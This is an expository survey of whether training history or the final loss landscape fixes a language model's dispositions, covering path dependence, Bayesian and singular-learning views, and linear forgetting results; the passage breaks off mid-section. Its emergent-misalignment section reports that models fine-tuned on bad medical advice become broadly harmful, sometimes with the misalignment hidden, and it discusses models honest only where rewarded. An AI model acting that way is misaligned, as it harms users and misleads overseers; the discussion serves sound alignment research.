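# Does Training History or the Final Loss Landscape Determine a Model's Dispositions?

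## What the question asks

In machine learning, path dependence means that a finished model's behaviour depends on the route its training took, even when the final objective stays the same. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained in a series of stages. Two models trained this way can reach the same score on the training objective and still act differently in situations the training never covered. One explanation is that the difference comes from the route, which includes the random starting point, the order of the data and the sequence of stages. The opposing view is that the final objective determines nearly everything and the route has little lasting effect. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because it bears on whether early training can give a model a lasting disposition (a stable tendency, such as honesty,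 to act in a certain way across situations) and whether later training can remove a bad one.

### Weights, loss and landscapes

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on a transformed result. Every connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe training as a search for good weights. The designers choose a loss function, which returns a larger number the further the network's predictions are from the right answers. A learning algorithm then changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss on the training data.

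The usual algorithm is gradient descent. At each step it works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all of them downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small batch of the data, so the order of the batches affects which weights training reaches. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, usually sets both the starting weights and the batch order.

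The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the model's weights. With two weights, you could draw it as hilly ground, with height showing the loss, but a language model has billions. Language models are typically overparameterized, which means they have more than enough weights to fit the training data, so many weight settings reach the lowest loss. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather, and argue that it is similarly sensitive to where it starts. They compare it to a ball on the ridge of a gable roof, where a tiny shift decides which side it rolls down.

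### The stages of a language model

Language models go through several rounds of training, each starting from the weights the previous one left. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for one family of open models. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continues the same task on 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of code, mathematics and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, which is close to common usage.

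Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example dialogues with good answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has labelled one as preferred. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a checker or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

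The order of these stages varies between developers. Olmo 3's reasoning model ends with reinforcement learning, while the flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, ends with SFT. Its developers trained five copies of the midtrained model by reinforcement learning on different domains, merged their weights, and fine-tuned the result. For two smaller models, they found that a coding expert was better when it started from a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) already trained on mathematics than when it started from the midtrained one. This suggests that the order of training affects capability, but it isn't evidence about honesty or any other disposition.

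### Where history can act

A finished model's weights fix its behaviour completely. If two models of the same design have identical weights and receive the same input, they assign the same probabilities to every possible output, whatever happened to either in training. *Mode Dynamics* (2026), a framework for following how a network's outputs change, starts from an exact identity. The output after $t$ steps is the initial output plus the sum of all the changes along the way:

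$$f(x,\theta_t) = f(x,\theta_0) + \sum_{\tau<t} \Delta f_\tau(x)$$

Each change depends on the weights $\theta_\tau$ at the moment it occurs, so the same push can have different effects early and late in training. This is a kind of path dependence, but the same final weights still give the same outputs, whichever path led to them. The dispute is therefore about why training ends at one weight setting rather than another that the objective also permits.

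During training, the next step depends on more than the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists the other places where a run's history is stored. Popular optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and the data loader keeps its place in a shuffled list. Two runs with identical weights can take different next steps if these differ. If the present state is defined to include all of this, the next step depends only on that state, regardless of how the run reached it. So anyone who tests whether an early stage matters has to say whether the optimizer's memory was carried over into the later stage or reset.

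### Why equal loss leaves room

Training loss is an average over the training data, so it doesn't constrain what a model does on inputs that never occur there. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* by training a small language model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe these strings: the counts match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in training, and the loss is the same however the model continues it. The model could still obey the first rule by adding b's until the counts matched, and it did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they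 followed the first rule.

This shows that a model's loss on a task does not determine its behaviour outside that task. It does not show that training history does, because the objective for the two extra models included extra data. The 43.7% still needs explaining, since an untrained model scores zero. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others with equal loss. The two sides disagree about whether that tendency comes from the shape of the loss landscape or from the path training takes across it.

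The same paper also covers models trained on most of the internet, for which zero-probability prompts may hardly exist. It starts with a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. For any tolerance and a long enough prompt, it proves that there is a second model whose predictions stay within that tolerance of the first on average but which gets the task wrong. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would ever find this second model. However, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared language models with equal pretraining loss and found that they performed differently on later tasks, though this is evidence only about performance.

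D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply it to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that if low-loss solutions can work in qualitatively different ways, a good test score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a new setting. For example, a model that is honest everywhere can have the same training loss as one that is honest only where the training data reward honesty.

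### Two readings of "final loss landscape"

The phrase can mean the loss of the last training stage alone, the final-stage landscape, or the combined loss on all the data the model ever saw. The distance between them can be large. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, study a model that goes through DPO and then SFT, and compare it with the best model for a mixture of the two losses:

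$$f_{\text{mix}} = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$$

In their toy example, some weight settings suit both objectives, but training on the objectives in sequence misses those settings and ends near the optimum for the last stage. They also prove that for some datasets, the gap between the mixed loss after sequential training and the best possible mixed loss never closes, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, however long the two stages run. The theorem covers a simplified model and specially constructed data, but experiments on two real language models, with one and eight billion weights, were consistent with it.

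The all-data reading suits people who see training as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with prior beliefs and updates them on evidence. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, spell out why order then drops out. For a fixed set of candidate functions $f$ and datasets $D_1$ to $D_T$,

$$p(f \mid D_1,\dots,D_T) \propto p(f)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(D_t \mid f),$$

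and a product is the same in any order. On this reading pretraining data matter because they are a large part of the total, and coming first gives them no special hold. Extremely wide networks can come close to this ideal. In networks of ordinary width the candidate functions themselves change during training, and the guarantee lapses. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that curriculum learning, the practice of presenting data in a helpful order, generally relies on networks failing to be indifferent to order. There is also an awkward matter of bookkeeping: until someone chooses $\lambda$, "all the data" does not define one landscape, and nobody has an obvious rate of exchange between trillions of tokens of web text and a short round of preference training.

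The final-stage reading suits the view that later training overwrites earlier training, which then matters only as a starting point. Forgetting is evidence for this view and against the all-data one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found only partial forgetting when it trained models by DPO on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, and in the reverse order. In the model trained on harmlessness first, the margin in favour of harmless answers fell from 0.925 to 0.707 after the helpfulness stage. In both orders, the model still picked the right answer on its earlier objective more often than the 50% expected by chance, in 61.4% and 55.4% of pairs. Someone who thinks training history determines dispositions will attribute this remainder to the first stage, while someone who favours the final loss landscape can reply that the second stage stopped too soon.

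A carefully designed order swap, which gives models the same data in different sequences, can separate these positions. Suppose one model is trained on A and then B, and another on B and then A. The all-data reading predicts no difference between them. The final-stage reading predicts a difference because the two runs end on different objectives, so finding one is not yet evidence that history matters. If both runs then finish with an identical stage C, both readings predict that the models will behave alike once C has run long enough, and any difference that remains is due to the training path. Both sides still need to explain how training selects among points with equally low loss. Landscape theorists appeal to the volume that different solutions occupy, while their opponents note that even in a linear model the starting weights can determine which solution gradient descent reaches.

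### Hebbar and Hubinger's definition

Much of the discussion in alignment goes back to a post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022), *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process and dynamics. When path dependence is strongest, the circuits (working parts inside the network) that form early vary from run to run, survive to the end and shape the final model. When it is weakest, runs produce similar models whatever the order of learning, and late training often replaces early circuits. Strong path dependence would help anyone who wants to check or correct a model halfway through training, but it would make outcomes less consistent, since two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get models with different goals.

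The post divides the idea into eight properties, lettered A to H:

- A, variance across runs
- B, sensitivity to small changes in the setup
- C, the existence of distinct clusters of outcomes
- D, the stability of those clusters during training
- E, the predictive power of the mid-training model
- F, sensitivity to early interventions
- G, the survival of circuits
- H, the existence of a closed-form inductive bias, meaning a rule that ranks possible final models without retracing the steps of training

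Several of these overlap, and they reduce to five senses that an experiment can test. There is no separate letter for latent traces, which are effects of earlier training that don't show in present behaviour, but G is the closest match.

| Sense | Letters | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between seeds | A, C | Reseed: repeat the run and change only the random seed |
| Sensitivity to small changes of setup | B | Change one setting, such as the learning rate, and keep the rest |
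| Dependence on order | H | Swap two stages ahead of an identical last stage |
| Persistence of properties seen in mid-training | D, E, F, G | Measure a property midway, intervene early in some runs, finish all runs alike |
| Latent traces | G in part | Match models on present scores, then retrain them identically or probe their insides |

Hebbar and Hubinger group the properties because they suspect the properties go together, but they say they have not proved this and warn that the properties may vary separately. One commenter on the post doubted that the whole field is in a "high" or "low" path dependence world, arguing that path dependence belongs to a particular training process and that some processes have much more of it than others. The same commenter noted that low path dependence is harder to establish, since it requires two models to be equivalent on practically every input. Another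 participant agreed, and added that developers could then choose the degree of path dependence.

A second exchange in the comments describes how a network could be path dependent in one of these senses but not in another. One commenter would have bet on almost no path dependence in most current architectures, given how well results replicate. Another replied with a toy network that was penalized for large weights during about the first 100 steps. It learned a different decision boundary than it did without the penalty, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. This commenter argued that nearly every random start might lead to one end state, while a simple deliberate intervention leads to another. The reply accepted this but did not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs the process would normally produce. The reseed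 test would therefore find no path dependence in such a network, even though an early intervention would have a large effect.

### The tests in use

Reseeding is the simplest test, but the result depends on the evaluation data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds from the same starting weights. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of speech. The best seed on the familiar recordings was the worst on the new ones. These figures measure accuracy, but a reseeding test of honesty could likewise miss a difference if it used only data similar to the training data.

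Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, swapped the order of early training and kept the last stage the same, as the argument requires. Pairs of small image classifiers started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits, with the optimizer's memory reset. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3% of images. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the early order changed which mistakes the networks made. In a longer run with five pairs, 50,000 updates of shared training did not remove the difference.

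On persistence, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine an agent that picks up the wrong goal in half of all runs, and ask whether an observer could tell halfway through which runs those will be. If the outcomes form stable clusters, they expect the effect of a weak early intervention to fade almost entirely, and a strong one to move the model permanently into the other cluster. Averaging over runs would hide this pattern, so the test needs a separate result for each run.

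Latent traces are the hardest to detect because the models look alike when tested. Reizinger and colleagues give the theoretical reason to expect such traces, which is that models with different weights can compute the same function yet respond differently to further training. The test is therefore to give identical new training to score-matched checkpoints, which are saved models with different histories but the same score on a behavioural test. Probes are an easier first check. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six successive stages and found that a simple linear readout of its internal activations could tell which stage a piece of material came from. Such a probe shows that the model retains a record of the training order, but only retraining can show whether that record affects the model's later behaviour.

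## The case that the landscape decides

If the landscape decides, something other than the route must explain why training reaches one low-loss solution out of many. The simplest explanation is volume. Some solutions fill far more of weight space than others, so a search with no strong bias will usually end in one of the big ones. The seed and the data order determine which solution a particular run reaches, but they don't change the odds. This view predicts that a different route, such as a new curriculum, also leaves the odds the same. Individual runs can still end in different solutions. If one solution fills 99% of the low-loss volume, about one run in a hundred should end somewhere else.

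### Training as Bayesian sampling

Suppose you draw a network's weights at random, again and again, and keep only the networks that fit the training data perfectly. The share of these that compute a function $f$ is the Bayesian posterior probability of $f$ given the training set $S$:

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$ before training, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ fits every training example and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Only $P(f)$ can therefore differ between two functions that fit, and it depends on the architecture and how the weights are drawn.

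Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch version of gradient descent. For each setup they typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from fresh random weights, stopping each copy when it first classified all its training examples correctly. The tasks were two-way classifications of images, film reviews and other data. The researchers counted two copies as the same function if they labelled every test item identically, and estimated each function's probability from the number of copies that reached it. They estimated the posterior separately with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches a Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers.

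The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures and variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of simple, low-error functions accounted for most of the posterior probability and most of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias towards good solutions is mostly present in the untrained network and that SGD adds second-order corrections. Changing the optimizer shifted the probabilities slightly. Changing the batch size also shifted them, but changing the learning rate could compensate. However, the test items were of the same kind as the training items, so the agreement is little evidence of how networks behave on inputs unlike any in training, where dispositions matter most.

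### Training without gradients

A more direct test is to remove the training path altogether. Guess-and-check draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. It has no data order, curriculum or optimizer memory, so if its networks generalize as well as SGD's, the training path can't be what makes SGD's networks generalize. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess-and-check and other gradient-free optimizers. On small training sets, the only ones for which these methods are computationally practical, they found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that low-loss solutions that generalize well occupy much more of weight space than those that don't.

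Later work disputed the result. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025), Peleg and Hein (2024) found confounding factors in the original experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Yang et al. (2026) then used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of weight space generalizes well, and their results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

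Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. To study the range in between, they used small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Guess-and-check would have taken too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that becomes less likely to return to a combination of training and test accuracy each time it visits. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the amount by which it had to reduce the likelihood of each one shows how many networks have that combination. The table gives test accuracy in percent for their base network on ten-way classification of handwritten digits and of clothing. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all the networks that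 fit the training data.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With 30 examples, gradient descent reaches unusual solutions that are far better than a random one. This advantage tends to shrink with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results. But at 600 examples, gradient descent still led by 5.4 to 13.5 points across the three architectures and two datasets. For a deeper network on the digits, its lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. These networks had at most about 150,000 weights, so extending the trend to language models is a guess.

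Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander and colleagues proved that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider for certain activation functions, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. With linear activations, guess-and-check becomes perfect as the network gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so at least in wide factorizations it contributes something that volume doesn't.

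A more favourable result for volume came in October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ training examples. They assumed that a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could explain the data. There are many ways to embed the small network in the large one, with room to vary every weight a little, and together these copies fill much more volume than the large networks that fit the data but generalize badly. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then, with high probability, at most about

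$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to $W$, whereas the number of weights grows with $W^2$, so extra width costs less than a simple count of weights would suggest. A similar guarantee holds even when some training labels are wrong and the network has to fit them anyway. The theorem is for ReLU networks, which output zero for negative inputs, and these fall outside the theorem of Alexander and colleagues about width, so the two results don't conflict.

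Applying the argument to dispositions exposes a further gap. Pakman and colleagues come close to identifying it when they point out that generalizing well depends on the test as well as the training set. A volume argument for honesty would work only if honest models filled more of weight space than models that are honest only where training rewards it. These experiments measured accuracy rather than honesty, and simplicity might favour either kind of model.

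### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the volume argument precise for the Bayesian case. It assigns each region of weight space a free energy:

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

The free energy $F$ of a region is the negative logarithm of the region's share of the posterior, up to a constant common to all regions and some smaller terms, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, so $nL$ measures how badly that solution fits the data as a whole. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how complex the solution is, meaning how precisely the weights must be set to achieve it.

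Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explains $\lambda$ with sums of squares in AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten weights and the loss near its minimum looks like $x_1^2 + \dots + x_{10}^2$, changing any weight raises the loss, and $\lambda$ is half the number of squares, or 5. If only eight of the weights appear in the sum, the other two can change without affecting the loss, so the minimum is called degenerate, and $\lambda$ is 4. Neural networks have more complicated geometry, but $\lambda$ is related to volume in the same way. Hoogland (2025) writes in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the volume of weight space with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum scales as $\epsilon^\lambda$. When $\epsilon$ is small, a lower $\lambda$ means more volume.

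The logarithm makes small differences in $\lambda$ matter. Take two solutions with equal loss, 10,000 training examples, and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 0.5 for one of them, which in Murfet's example means one square fewer in the sum, or one extra free direction. The $nL$ terms cancel, and the odds are

$$e^{0.5 \log 10{,}000} = 10{,}000^{0.5} = 100$$

so the posterior favours the simpler solution 100 to 1. This is exactly the situation in dispute, since the solutions have the same loss. *You Are What You Eat* and *Patterning* (2026) both apply the theory to such choices, and in the second the local learning coefficient determines which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favours. Data order doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

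When the losses differ, the amount of data matters more. Suppose the more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, the posterior still favours the simpler solution by about 12 to 1. The two are equally probable at about 4,200 examples, and at 10,000 the posterior favours the complex one by about 220 to 1. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that if the intended behaviour is complicated and a cruder, misaligned rule fits nearly as well, the posterior can favour the crude rule until there is enough data, even though the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. On this account, the objective and the quantity of data are enough to produce a bad disposition, without any accident of history.

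The formula leaves out smaller terms, and one of them depends on the distribution of starting weights. That term doesn't grow with $n$, so it stops mattering in the limit. But Murfet says in the AXRP interview that it was large enough to affect his group's experiments on a toy model. For example, a 100-to-1 advantage for the simpler region can disappear if that region started with a hundredth of the other's probability.

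### Does gradient descent reach the posterior?

All of this describes Bayesian learning, which nobody uses to train language models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise from its small batches had the right strength and were the same in every direction and at every point, but real gradient noise isn't so uniform. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one earlier attempt to treat SGD as a Bayesian sampler assumed bowl-shaped minima, while those of neural networks are degenerate. That derivation fails because of the same flat directions that make $\lambda$ informative.

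Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong claim, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of SGD, does this in principle but would take unrealistically long. They endorse a weaker claim, that training ends up in each low-loss region in proportion to the region's volume, whatever happens inside it. They estimated the volume around one small language model, Pythia 31M, and put the chance of drawing a near-equivalent network at random at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Blind guessing would therefore almost never work in practice. Training needs gradients to get near a good solution, and volume could affect only which of the solutions reachable by gradients it finds.

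Some evidence suggests that degeneracy does matter in training. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that the noisy version of SGD, once near zero loss, drifts towards more degenerate solutions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with transformers, the networks behind most language models, trained to solve regression problems given in their prompts. The transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and later settled on a more complex one that memorized. The free energy formula predicts the same order as the number of examples grows, but the experiment tracked training steps, and no theorem connects the two.

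Murfet says in the AXRP interview that the link is easier to argue for when two solutions are close together, for example when training could accommodate a new pattern in one of two ways. If they are far apart in weight space, the choice between them depends on the whole course of training and is hard to translate into Bayesian terms. An honest model and one that only appears honest might be far apart in this sense, which would make the theory least reliable for the comparison that matters most to alignment.

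### Separate runs that end up alike

If the landscape decides, different models trained on similar data should also develop in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests this on 1,418 checkpoints of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models came from three architectures and two training datasets, and many were trained with several random seeds. At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the probability the model gave to each word in ordinary sentences from how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to its context.

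All the models went through the same phases. They first predicted common words, then relied increasingly on short sequences of words, and finally changed more slowly. At their best, the three simple measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves, six for each architecture. From step 80 onwards, these models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across both seeds and architectures. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of the phases.

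This is good evidence against the idea that every training run turns out differently, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about dispositions. First, the simple measures explained the most early in training. For the largest models, the share they explained later fell towards half, while those models were getting better at standard tests. Differences in honesty between assistants probably lie in the part these measures don't explain. Second, all these models learned from a broad mixture of text throughout, and none received the data in a deliberately different order. The study therefore shows that models are similar across seeds and designs, but it doesn't test curricula.

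Comparing weights instead of predictions is harder, because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. If you swap two of them together with all their connections, the weights change but the function doesn't. Two runs can therefore find the same solution with the neurons in different places. Averaging their weights then usually gives a bad network, and the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier, a rise in loss on the way from one trained model to the other. To remove this effect, researchers reorder the neurons of model B to match model A, a step written $\pi$, and then measure the loss along the line

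$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\pi(\theta_B), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barrier would usually vanish after such matching. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa supported this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) by connecting separately trained image classifiers with no barrier. However, the networks had to be wide, and they also gave a counterexample to the general claim. Where the conjecture holds, runs that look far apart are in one connected low-loss region, which leaves less for training history to determine. But a path of low training loss can still join two models that behave differently on inputs the training data didn't cover.

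### Why narrow bad advice leads to broad misalignment

The most detailed landscape account of a disposition concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. This is puzzling because a much smaller change, learning to give bad advice only on medical questions, would have fit the training data.

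The researchers first had to show that a narrow solution was possible at all. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce one. The model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when they diluted it enough to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. What worked was an extra penalty on any change of behaviour outside medicine:

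$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers on non-medical questions have moved from the original chat model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model could also seem misaligned only on medical questions, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights, so training had taught the general misalignment but hidden it.

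Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups. One added a single vector to the model's internal activations. The other two used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, in a smaller and a larger version. They measured efficiency by scaling each solution up and down and recording the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with smaller weights. To measure stability, they mixed each solution $x$ with a random direction $y$ at right angles to it:

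$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon\,y$$

As the noise $\epsilon$ grew, the narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's in every setup. In terms of the volume argument, the general solution seems to sit in a broader region, though the researchers did not estimate $\lambda$.

Their last test is the most useful for judging whether history matters. They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training on the bad medical advice. In both the vector and the adapter setups, the model returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. Training directly and training through a narrow model therefore led to the same disposition. This is a persistence test of the kind described earlier, and the effect of the narrow stage did not persist.

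The general solution has lower loss than the narrow one, however, and the discussion under the post was about why. One commenter objected that the difference was unsurprising, because the narrow model had been trained with an extra penalty that nobody should expect to improve its fit to the medical data. That weakens the efficiency result but doesn't explain the reversion, which happened after the penalty was removed. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs something like an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that its training loss is high whenever the check fails. Another commenter doubted this, since language models are good at recognizing medical questions. The reply was that even slight uncertainty raises the loss, without any outright mistakes. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If the narrow model is 95% sure that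 the question calls for bad advice, and gives bad advice with that probability, its loss is higher by $-\log 0.95$, about 0.05, than that of a model that always gives bad advice. The participants offered this as a hypothesis for further testing.

None of this explains why one small change can make a model broadly misaligned. Turner and colleagues themselves ask why pretraining gives models such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment. The adapters in these experiments change a model whose other weights stay fixed, so the adapters' loss landscape depends on what those weights already contain. Someone who thinks history decides can argue that this settles the question in their favor, since pretraining shaped the landscape that fine-tuning descended.

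The reply in the comments is based on the content of the pretraining text. Characters who do one kind of harm in human writing often do others, so a model that predicts text well will learn to associate these traits. Emergent misalignment also occurs in models of different families and sizes, which suggests that this association doesn't depend on the details of one developer's training run. This is still a landscape explanation if all the data count as part of the objective, but it implies that the last stage's data alone don't determine the outcome. One commenter wondered whether pretraining a model to sort medical from non-medical text would make the narrow solution easier to learn. That experiment would show whether different pretraining content changes the result. To test history separately from content, researchers would need to pretrain two models on the same text in different orders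 and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice.

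## The case that training history decides

If many weight settings have zero loss, the one gradient descent reaches depends on the path it takes, which depends on where it started.

### Two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example is the input (1, 1), for which the right answer is 1. The loss is therefore zero at every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally, because they affect the output equally, and training ends at (0.5, 0.5).

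Now suppose a second model trains on an earlier task before this one, with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. Only the first weight affects the output on that input, so the earlier task moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). When the final task begins, the model's output is already correct because 1 + 0 = 1. The loss and gradient are therefore zero, and the weights stay at (1, 0). Both models finish the final task with a perfect score, but on the input (1, −1), which neither has seen, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

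Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the general rule for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{start}} + X^{+}(y - Xw_{\text{start}})$$

$X$ is a table with one training input per row and $y$ lists the right answers, so $y - Xw_{\text{start}}$ lists the model's errors when the stage begins. Multiplying those errors by $X^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $X$, gives the smallest change of weights that removes them all. Gradient descent ends at the zero-loss weights nearest to its start because every step is a combination of the training inputs, so training never moves the weights in a direction that has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. In the example, (1, −1) is such a direction, so the final task leaves the weights' component along it unchanged. Running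 the last stage for longer doesn't change that component either, since the formula already gives the weights after the loss has stopped falling.

A model with more weights can retain more of the effects of its earlier training. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) studies a linear model that learns task A and then task B, which has the same answers but randomly rotated inputs. With enough weights, the final model does well on both. Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the right answers are, only if the directions the two tasks use either coincide or are at right angles. Random directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so training on B barely changes what the model learned from A.

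These results concern accuracy in linear models. Evron and colleagues note that they carry over to extremely wide networks that stay close to linear during training, but ordinary networks also change their internal features. An early disposition can survive later training in this way only to the extent that it affects behaviour the later data do not constrain.

### How long the difference lasts

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form it adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The two-weight model then has a single best setting, with both weights equal and just under 0.5, and the run that started from (1, 0) drifts towards it. In any direction that the training data leave free, the difference $\delta$ between two runs shrinks exponentially:

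$$\delta(t) = \delta(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

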